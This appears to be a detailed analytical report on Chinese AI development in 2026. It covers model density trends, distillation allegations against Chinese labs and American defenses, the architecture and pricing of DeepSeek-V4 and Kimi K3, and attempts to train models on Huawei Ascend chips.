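To estimate the top number, the researchers trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to about 800 million parameters. They fitted a curve that predicts the error on test answers from a model's size. Models this small mostly guess on the tests, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve, which converts the error into a score. They used the two curves to work backward from a model's score to the size of the matching reference model. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

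Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open models using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. They found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

Density that doubles every 3.5 months grows almost 11 times a year, while the estimates for the fall in training costs discussed under V3 were between 1.7 and 4 times. One reason for the difference is that density does not account for how long a model trained. The reference curve assumes 1 trillion tokens. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better data. For a model of fixed size, training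 on 15 trillion tokens takes more than ten times as much computation as training on 1.4 trillion. Part of the gain therefore depends on training chips, which China lacks.

The study has other weaknesses. Some developers tune their models to the popular tests, which inflates density, as the researchers acknowledge. The largest model used for the size curve had fewer than a billion parameters, so the densities of large models are extrapolated. Five of the ten authors work for ModelBest, whose MiniCPM models are among the densest in the study.

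Xiao and colleagues report a finding that seems to contradict the success of distillation. Of the pruned and distilled models they examined, only Google's Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. They suspect that developers had not trained the others long enough after shrinking them. The study also covers only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, whereas the models distilled from R1 learned reasoning from its examples after finishing their basic training.

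### Where small models fall short

Facts are harder to compress than skills. A model that can reason doesn't need to store the answer to every arithmetic problem, but it can't work out when an obscure university opened. Earlier research suggests that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for 2 to 4 GB of facts, however well its developer trains it.

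*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether the densing law applies to factual knowledge, using 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Among 100 open-weight models, newer ones scored about the same as older ones of the same size. The law predicts that the share of correct answers should rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but the measured rise was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

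Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the analysis and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also showed that Li's estimates of the size of secret American models were unreliable. But the finding that factual recall had not improved held up in every check they made. They added that this finding doesn't refute the densing law for other abilities.

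Li also found that an MoE model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. A model with broad knowledge therefore needs a lot of memory but not necessarily a lot of computation. A small model that looks facts up through web search needs less memory, and this may explain why MiniCPM5-2B does well on GAIA despite its poor scores on knowledge tests.

Long tasks are the other main weakness. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its errors completes a 50-step task 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 8% of the time. *别再问追没追上* (王零壹, 2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, collects user reports that fit this pattern. Users praised small Chinese models for short coding jobs, private documents and Chinese text, but preferred Claude or GPT for work that ran for hours. One user's 35-billion-parameter Qwen model lost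 track of which folder it was working in when its context was limited to 32,000 tokens. It finished the job with 128,000 tokens, but the longer context needs more memory for the KV cache.

Small models are best suited to narrow, repetitive jobs. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* tested how well models extract relationships from text, such as which person works for which company. After training for this task, a Qwen model with 500 million parameters scored 0.828 on general texts, compared with 0.844 for the best model six times its size. It took about 0.2 seconds per extraction on an ordinary processor. A company that sorts millions of documents this way can save its scarce AI chips for harder work.

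### The allegations about American models

Alibaba distilled its small models from larger ones that it had to train first. A Chinese company can avoid part of the cost of training a large model by distilling an American one instead. American companies generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

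In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said it had traced some accounts to particular employees. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a letter to Congress that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

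The US government then made the same accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies, including Alibaba, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory is careless in places. For example, its sources for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 include American models released after both, though the names may refer to later updates of the two.

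In October, The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* cited a report by The Information that both companies had relied heavily on the model for new releases. On September 30, OpenAI said it had linked a core part of one campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on ordinary web pages and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and that nobody has published the server logs or training data that would settle the latest claims.

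There is some indirect evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* observes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is good at general tasks but weak at hacking, a subject on which Claude's filters block most advanced answers. A model trained on Claude's outputs would show this pattern, but so would one whose developer had given hacking little attention.

Distillation plausibly took place on a large scale, since several American companies report it independently and Anthropic describes detailed account evidence. How much the Chinese models gained is far less certain. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for R1's distilled models, while MiniMax's 13 million are about 16 times that number. An Anthropic manager quoted in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* called the gains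 "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic also competes with these developers and supports export controls.

American developers use distillation too, mostly to make cheaper versions of their own models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early training of its Inkling model.

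### What the new defenses changed

American companies now look for coordinated accounts and repetitive requests, share information with each other, and hide more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data collected from Claude by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also reported banning tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting, according to IBTimes UK.

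These figures are Anthropic's own and cover only the campaigns it can detect. The Chinese developers also reportedly turned to OpenAI, whose defenses seemed weaker, so the total amount of distillation may have fallen much less than distillation from Anthropic's models. Some developers buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which is harder to stop.

The defenses can't undo what Chinese models have already learned. Chinese developers can keep using their own large models to teach small ones, but these teachers may fall further behind the American ones. Tom's Hardware estimates that restrictions on distillation and chips could increase China's lag to nine months. It will be hard to separate their effects, because the US restricted the rental of Nvidia chips abroad only five weeks after Anthropic announced its results.

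## DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, and the cost of running large models

While Chinese developers improved their small models, their largest ones kept growing. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, with a large version, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. All three are open-weight MoE models. The last column of the table uses the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

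| Model | Released | Total parameters, billions | Active parameters, billions | Training tokens, trillions | Training operations, × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | – | – |
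| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 | 8 for reading, 16 for writing | 45 | 4.3 |

V4-Pro uses only 3% of its parameters for each token, compared with almost 6% for V3. But it is so much larger that it still has a third more active parameters than V3, and training it took about three times as many operations. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as *Kimi K2* (2025). In a short conversation, the biggest models of 2026 therefore do more arithmetic per token than their predecessors. Their designers saved computation mainly in long conversations, where looking back at earlier tokens becomes the largest part of the work.

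Long conversations matter because agents reread their instructions, code and earlier results at every step, and can easily accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### Two kinds of compressed attention

DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, stored one cache entry per token in each of its 61 layers. A small component called an indexer scored all the earlier tokens, and the model read only the highest-scoring ones in full. This reduced computation, but the whole cache still had to stay in memory.

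*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the new models, describes two methods that alternate from layer to layer:

- Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry, using weights learned in training. An indexer then picks the most relevant entries. In a text of a million tokens, V4-Flash has 250,000 entries in such a layer and reads 512 of them.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry. That leaves about 7,800 entries for a million tokens, few enough for the model to read them all.

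The first method gives the model a fairly detailed view of a few passages, and the second gives it a coarse view of the whole text. Both keep uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens, which usually matter most for predicting the next word.

The size of the saving follows from the number of layers of each kind. V4-Flash has 21 layers with the first method and 20 with the second, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). Each token therefore adds:

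21 ÷ 4 + 20 ÷ 128 ≈ 5.4 entries

V3.2 added 61 entries, so V4-Flash stores about 9% as many. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's cache is 7% as large as V3.2's, and differences in bytes per entry can explain the gap between the two figures.

### What the 27% and 10% mean

DeepSeek reports that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and 10% of its cache. V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's operations.

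V4-Pro's active parameters alone require about 98 billion operations per token. If that is at most 27% of V3.2's total at a million tokens, V3.2 needed at least 360 billion, of which its own active parameters account for only 74 billion. Roughly four fifths or more of V3.2's arithmetic at that length therefore went to finding and reading earlier text, which is the part V4 reduces. With a short prompt that part is small, and V4-Pro needs about a third more arithmetic than V3.2. V4-Flash needs less than V3.2 at any length because it has far fewer active parameters.

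The smaller cache is probably worth more to China than the reduction in arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that V4-Flash's successor has a cache of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. Calculated from these ratios, the cache for a million-token conversation is about 50 GB in V3.2, 5 GB in V4-Pro, 3.6 GB in V4-Flash and 0.9 GB in V4.1-Flash.

Eight Ascend 950DTs have 1,152 GB of memory between them. V4-Pro's parameters fill at least 850 GB, even though most are stored in 4 bits each. That leaves about 300 GB at most, which would hold six conversations of a million tokens each with V3.2's cache, or 60 with V4-Pro's. Serving more conversations at once makes batches larger, so the chips can generate more text with the same amount of HBM. American companies can also use the published method, but they are less short of HBM.

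### Four-bit numbers and overlapped communication

DeepSeek stores the parameters of V4's experts in FP4, a 4-bit format. In the later stages of training, it rounded them to 4 bits so that the model could learn to tolerate the rounding errors. So far the smaller format mainly saves memory, because current chips multiply 4-bit parameters by 8-bit activations no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could do it a third more efficiently. The indexer already runs faster because it works entirely in FP4.

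The other change overlaps network communication with computation. In each MoE layer, the chips send tokens to their experts, perform two rounds of matrix multiplication and send the results back. DeepSeek's software divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chips compute one wave, they receive the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested this on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports that it ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast for small, urgent batches.

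The report also works out how fast the network has to be. For every token sent to an expert, V4-Pro performs 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token and d is the width of the expert, 3,072. Dividing one by the other gives:

6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

Each gigabyte per second of network bandwidth can therefore support about 6.1 TFLOPS of computation. At that ratio, an Ascend 950DT, with 1,034 TFLOPS in FP8, needs 168 gigabytes per second, and its connection to the Atlas 950's network carries 1,000. Nvidia's H800 would need about 320, far more than the 50 that its network card provides. V4's design therefore suits Huawei's combination of slow processors and fast links. DeepSeek also dropped V3's rule that each token could be sent to experts on at most four servers.

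### V4.1-Flash replaces V4-Pro

DeepSeek soon stopped offering its largest model, V4-Pro. It announced on September 10 that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from September 14 until V4.1-Pro was ready (DeepSeek, 2026). Its list of releases still did not include V4.1-Pro on November 10 (DeepSeek, 2026).

V4.1-Flash has a third as many parameters as V4-Pro, not counting another 196 billion in a lookup memory, of which the model reads only a little at a time. DeepSeek says the base version of V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, but that much larger models still do better on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

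The new model needs especially little compute to process a prompt. It has 40 layers, and it calculates the cache for the upper 20 directly from the output of the lower 20. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the upper half, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token to process a prompt and 16 billion to generate text. Several layers also share one cache, stored in FP4. As a conversation grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter.

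DeepSeek also saves old caches on solid-state drives (SSDs), so returning users do not pay for the model to read the same text again. V4.1-Flash needs an eighth of the SSD space V4-Flash did. It no longer saves the entries for the most recent tokens and instead recalculates them approximately when the conversation resumes.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot chose a much larger model, Kimi K3, which has 896 experts per layer and sends each token to 16 of them. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters, more than double V4-Pro's. Before the report came out, *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* had estimated 50 billion, less than half the reported figure.

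K3 also limits the cost of processing long texts, but by a different method. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Each of these layers has a fixed-size memory and overwrites part of it after every token, so a million tokens take up no more room than a thousand. This inevitably loses details, but the other 24 layers use conventional attention, with a cache that grows with the text, and can look up exact passages.

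A second new component, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers' results instead of adding them all together. Moonshot says its changes to the design, data and training together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning training computation into ability. But K3 needs more than three times as much arithmetic as K2 for each token it processes.

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), does not state how much computation the training took. If K3 had been trained on only as much text as K2, the total would be about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as for V4-Pro. More text would raise the total proportionally.

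K3's parameters take up roughly 1.5 terabytes in a 4-bit format, which exceeds the combined memory of ten Ascend 950DTs. Moonshot recommends running the model on systems with at least 64 closely linked processors. Nvidia's 72-processor racks and Huawei's SuperPoDs both qualify.

In October, Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is K3 with much more reinforcement learning and other post-training, so the figures for K3's size still apply.

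### Prices and cost per task

Developers charge separately for new input, cached input and output. The last column of the table gives the cost of a hypothetical agent task with 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 30,000 output tokens.

| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at launch | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | $0.48 |
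| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak hours | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.11 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.59 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | $0.42 |

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reports that V4.1-Flash costs half as much outside peak hours. Moonshot charges $2 for new input and $10 for output with K3.1 Pro, according to The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The leading American models cost more. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* puts the price of a million tokens of output at $20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

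Prices per token can mislead, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same job. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), therefore compared the full cost of tasks that both V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had solved. It chose GPT-5.4 mini because no other American model was neither much weaker than V4-Pro nor much more expensive per token. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

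The price list helps explain this wide range. V4-Pro's new input cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini's, but its cached input cost less than a fifth as much. In the example above, V4-Pro is 14% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. If 95% of the input came from the cache instead of 90%, it would be 13% cheaper. (Moonshot reports that more than 90% of input comes from the cache when customers use its models for coding.)

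CAISI's comparison is already out of date because customers who request V4-Pro now get V4.1-Flash at the lower price. Nobody has repeated the comparison as carefully for the new model. In DeepSeek's own chart, described in Tamindir's *DeepSeek'in Yeni Modeli Bazı Testlerde Claude'u Geride Bıraktı* (2026), an October update of V4.1-Flash cost about $0.20 per task on DeepSWE, a test of software development, compared with $6 to $12 for Claude Opus 5.

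K3's cost advantage is smaller. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that K3's best result on BrowseComp, a test of web research, cost $2.03 per task, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Efficiency, token use and profit margins

A low cost per task can come from using fewer tokens, from spending less on each token or from accepting a smaller profit.

DeepSeek's October update reduced the average cost of a DeepSWE task from about $0.50 to $0.20. Exame's *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas* (2026) reports that the price per token had not changed, so the new version must have used far fewer tokens, or at least fewer of the expensive ones. Opus 5 costs 30 to 60 times as much per task. Its output price is 21 to 42 times as high, so most of the difference comes from the price of each token rather than the number used.

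DeepSeek doesn't seem to sell below cost. Internal figures obtained by The Information show a gross margin of 44.6% for January to July 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸算力助攻AI獲利爆發 德銀估推理API毛利率高達80%*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, which normally don't include research or training new models. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax earn a margin of only about 30% on inference.

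American companies probably have higher margins, but that can't easily explain the whole difference in price. If OpenAI spent only $1.20 to generate a million output tokens with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is what DeepSeek charges at peak hours, its gross margin would be 94%. V4.1-Flash is probably also much cheaper to run, as expected of a model with only 16 billion active parameters.

The evidence for Kimi K3 is weaker. K3 has 6.5 times as many active parameters as V4.1-Flash uses to generate output, but its output price is at least 12.5 times as high. Moonshot then charged a third less for K3.1 Pro, which is the same size. Moonshot may have found cheaper ways to run the model or accepted a lower profit.

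Chinese developers can charge low prices and still be short of computing power. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek's service was down for about five hours in October, and experts cited in Folha de Pernambuco's *DeepSeek atualiza modelo de IA e intensifica disputa com concorrentes dos EUA* blamed a lack of computing power. DeepSeek charges double at peak hours, which encourages customers to move flexible work to quieter times.

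### Running DeepSeek's models on Ascend

Moving a model to another type of chip mostly means rewriting its kernels, the small programs that carry out its basic operations. V4's unusual attention would have required hundreds of separate operations. DeepSeek combined most of them into larger kernels, written in a programming language called TileLang, so there are fewer kernels to adapt. By the time it released V4, DeepSeek had also tested overlapping communication with computation on Ascend, but the code it published then was only for Nvidia's chips.

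In early December 2026, DeepSeek published the software that runs V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950. The code covers kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling, and was already serving many DeepSeek customers, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens. Half of all requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each user then got 138 tokens a second.

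DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with an Nvidia Blackwell system, using about two hours of data from its live service.

| Per chip | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode throughput | – | – | about 42% |
| Revenue per hour | $17.60 | $47.50 | 37% |
| Rated memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Rated FP8 arithmetic, TFLOPS | 1,034 | about 4,500 | 23% |

The rated figures for Blackwell are those of the B300. Relative to Blackwell, the 950DT's decode throughput is much closer to its memory bandwidth than to its arithmetic throughput, as expected if memory limits decode. The Ascend produced about 84% as much text per unit of bandwidth as the Nvidia chip. That is a good result for new software on a new processor, though it comes from DeepSeek's own measurements of a single model.

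Deutsche Bank used these data to estimate a gross margin of about 80% for V4.1-Flash on the 950DT, which implies a cost of around $3.50 per chip-hour. The estimate is plausible if the chips stay busy, because a chip bought for $37,000 and used continuously for three years costs $1.40 an hour, leaving about $2.10 for the server, network and electricity. But if DeepSeek collected its data at peak prices, the same traffic at off-peak prices would bring in half as much, and the margin would fall to 60%. The bank also thinks DeepSeek may pay Huawei less for chips than other customers do.

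Other companies can use the published code for free, but they have to supply their own systems for storing caches and distributing requests among chips. They also need chips, and Deutsche Bank considers the shortage of Chinese processors the biggest problem.

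## Attempts to train models on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's live service shows that Ascend processors can run a large model for paying customers, but using them to train one has been harder. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. The company never completed a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. People in the industry blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and poor software.

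Huawei itself had trained two large models on its Ascend chips by then. Several other companies have since trained models on Chinese chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly trying again.

### Why training is harder than inference

An inference service runs many separate copies of a model, so if a chip fails, the operator loses one copy and sends its users to another. In training, thousands of chips work in lockstep on the same model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 Nvidia chips, points out that a single slow server therefore stalls the whole job.

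Failures also become frequent in a large cluster. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips has a failure about every five hours. If lost work and restarting take 20 minutes per failure, the job loses about 6% of its time. The actual loss can be larger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on Nvidia B300s with an MFU of 21% in steady operation. The slow warm-up after restarts reduced the average to 18%, a loss of one seventh.

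Training also takes far more memory than running a model. The usual method stores a high-precision copy of each parameter and two running averages that guide the parameter's next update. At four bytes per value, these take up 19.2 terabytes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, enough to fill the memory of 150 Ascend 910Cs. Storing the parameters to run the model takes less than a terabyte.

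Training also needs software that inference doesn't. After each prediction, the chips work backward through the model to calculate how every parameter should change, and each operation needs a second program for this backward pass. DeepSeek's published code for running V4.1-Flash on Ascend does not solve this problem.

All of these losses reduce MFU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for an MFU above 40% and looking for a fault if it falls below 30%. It estimates that one common way of sharing parameters among chips loses 10% to 15% of the time with only 64 chips. Splitting a model into four successive stages leaves chips idle for another 15% to 25%.

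### The documented runs

The table lists training runs on Chinese chips, with DeepSeek-V3 for comparison. A dash means that no figure is available. The figures come from the developers, with two exceptions. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the chip count for V4-Pro to the Shenzhen government, and the entry for Meituan's LongCat-2.0 comes from Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures*.

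| Model | Total parameters, billions | Active parameters, billions | Chips | Stage | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei, 2025) | 135 | 135 | 8,192 Ascend | Pretraining | over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, 2025) | 718 | – | about 6,000 Ascend | Pretraining | 30.0% |
| TeleChat3 (China Telecom, 2025) | 105 | 4.7 | Ascend 910B, number unknown | Pretraining | – |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | – | – | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Full training | – |
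| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026) | 1,600 | 49 | about 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training | 34.2% |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom, 2026) | 285 | 17 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pretraining | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 | 37 | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | Pretraining | 39% |

A higher model FLOPs utilization (MFU) does not always mean more useful work per chip. An Ascend 910C at 34.2% of its 16-bit peak does about 267 trillion useful operations a second, while a B300 at only 21% does about 470 trillion. The H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 did about 385 trillion each.

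### Huawei's Pangu models

The first of Huawei's two models, *Pangu Ultra* (2025), is the strongest evidence that Ascend chips can handle a long pretraining run. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens. It is a dense model, so the usual rule gives:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than three times the computation for DeepSeek-V3 and slightly more than for V4-Pro. Huawei reports that the run was stable. It had changed the model's design to prevent loss spikes, sudden jumps in the prediction error that can permanently damage a model. It also rearranged the pipeline, which cut the share of time chips spent waiting for each other from 30.45% to 6.8%.

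Dense models are relatively easy to train efficiently because every token needs the same amount of computation. MoE models are harder because the router assigns tokens to chips during the run. Huawei's second model, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), began with an MFU of only 18.9% on about 4,000 chips and reached 30.0% on about 6,000. Total speed rose 2.4 times, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second. The additional chips account for a factor of 1.5, and better software for a factor of 1.6.

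Huawei made the gain partly by reducing traffic between servers, much as DeepSeek had done for V3, and by sending data while the chips were computing. To fit the model to the hardware, its engineers also simulated about 10,000 possible designs. They chose one with fewer, wider layers because the Ascend 910B does arithmetic quickly relative to its memory and network speed. In the simulation, a design with 61 layers trained almost 15% faster than one with 66.

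The resulting model has almost the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers and eight of 256 experts used for each token, so the two training runs are easy to compare. Each Ascend chip processed about 243 tokens a second, while each H800 processed about 1,540, more than six times as many. The 910B has roughly half the peak speed of a 910C, so the H800's higher peak speed and higher utilization (39% against 30%) together explain a factor of about 3.3. The rest of the gap may come from longer training texts or a different way of counting operations. By either factor, comparing utilization alone greatly understates the difference in speed between the two systems.

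Both Pangu runs are also a best case for software support, because the company that trained the models had designed the chips.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is the most detailed account from outside Huawei. The institute trained all of V4-Pro's parameters on a CloudMatrix 384 system and raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 11.67% to 34.22%, a 2.93-fold gain that was as useful for this job as having almost three times as many chips.

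The engineers first found that communication took up 52% of the total running time of all the chips' operations. Only about a seventh of this communication time was spent on traffic to and from experts, which had been a major problem for V3 with its slower H800 links. On CloudMatrix, most of the communication time went to combining partial results and passing data between pipeline stages.

The computation itself had two weak points:

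- V4's sparse attention ran slowly. The backward pass for this one operation took up 17% of computing time, and most of that went to moving data rather than arithmetic. Ordinary matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix unit at least 85% busy.
- A single training step started more than 206,000 small programs. Of these, 58% finished in under 20 microseconds and together accounted for only 2% of the time. But many of the slightly longer ones did little except copy data or convert number formats.

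To reduce communication, the engineers split individual matrix operations between two chips instead of four. They moved much of the training data for the parameters into the servers' ordinary memory and fetched each portion just before the chips needed it. They also merged chains of small programs, which made one common operation almost nine times as fast. An AI agent rewrote other programs, making them up to 11.9 times as fast, but it made the slow attention step only about 1.2 times as fast.

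These are substantial improvements, and the training raised V4-Pro's average score on four tests of its new task, setting up optimization problems such as delivery schedules, from 70% to 77%. But this was post-training, which provides little evidence about whether the same system could pretrain a model.

One reason is that the run was short. The institute trained V4-Flash for 800 steps without an invalid result to show that training was stable. At the stated batch size, that is at most 0.84 billion tokens, while DeepSeek pretrained V4-Flash on 32 trillion, about 38,000 times as many. A fault that occurs once a month would probably not appear in such a short test, and restarting would lose little work if it did.

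The cluster was also small. The paper reports 128 "Ascend 910C NPUs" with 64 gigabytes of memory each. A complete 910C has 128 gigabytes, so the 128 are evidently dies, which make up 64 processors. Post-training also starts from parameters that already work and changes them only slightly. In pretraining, the parameters start random and change much more, so small numerical errors have more opportunity to make the run fail.

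The 34.22% figure is still relevant to pretraining because both stages use the same forward and backward computations. It indicates how much performance good software can get from the chips while everything is working, but not how often a cluster of 10,000 chips would stop.

### Pretraining outside Huawei

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has the longest public record of pretraining on Ascend. According to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), it trained an earlier model on 640 Nvidia A100s, then moved to a cluster with up to about 8,000 Ascend chips. Its next series, TeleChat3, included an MoE model trained on 15 trillion tokens. With only 4.7 billion active parameters, this model took about 4 × 10²³ operations to train, a twenty-fifth of Pangu Ultra's total. The company did not disclose how efficiently the chips worked or how often they failed, according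 to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026).

In early December 2026 China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which it had pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. It had also livestreamed the cluster's status for three days in late November. This openness was unusual, but three good days do not show how reliable the cluster was over a whole training run.

China Telecom designed the model around the 910C's strengths, as Huawei had done with Pangu. The chip is fast at multiplying matrices but weaker at simpler element-by-element work and short of memory bandwidth. The company therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. Removing pipeline stages added another 16%.

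*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports three further improvements. The engineers tested each separately on 1,024 chips, where the improvements shortened a 31.8-second training step by 9.1%, 6.9% and 15.2%. If the savings were independent, together they would raise throughput by 39%. Global Times reports an overall gain of only 15% to 30% from all the work on the system and the model, so the savings probably overlap or shrink on the full cluster.

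Meituan's run may be more important because it used 50,000 accelerators, six times as many as China Telecom's. Global Times, a state newspaper, also reports that ByteDance has finished pretraining its open-source Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, but it doesn't name the chips' makers or give their utilization. Smaller projects have used other Chinese brands. For example, *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 Hygon accelerators, whose combined peak speed is about that of 44 H100s.

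Some claims about Chinese chips go further than the developers' own documents. News reports said Z.ai, also called Zhipu, had trained its large language model GLM-5 entirely on Huawei hardware. Z.ai's technical report describes adapting GLM-5 to Chinese chips for inference, which means running the model after it has been trained. *SLAI T-Rex* lists GLM-5 among the models whose developers relied on training systems built for Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Z.ai did say it had trained GLM-Image, a much smaller image generator, on Huawei's Ascend chips from start to finish.

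Huawei has said that DeepSeek-V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips. That could mean anything from a short post-training stage to a large share of pretraining. A large share seems unlikely, because the Chinese financial newspaper STAR Market Daily reported in November that DeepSeek had so far used Huawei's Ascend chips mainly for inference.

### DeepSeek-V5 and Alibaba's next Qwen

The same newspaper reported that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) says the plan covers pretraining, the stage where leading Chinese developers have relied most on Nvidia.

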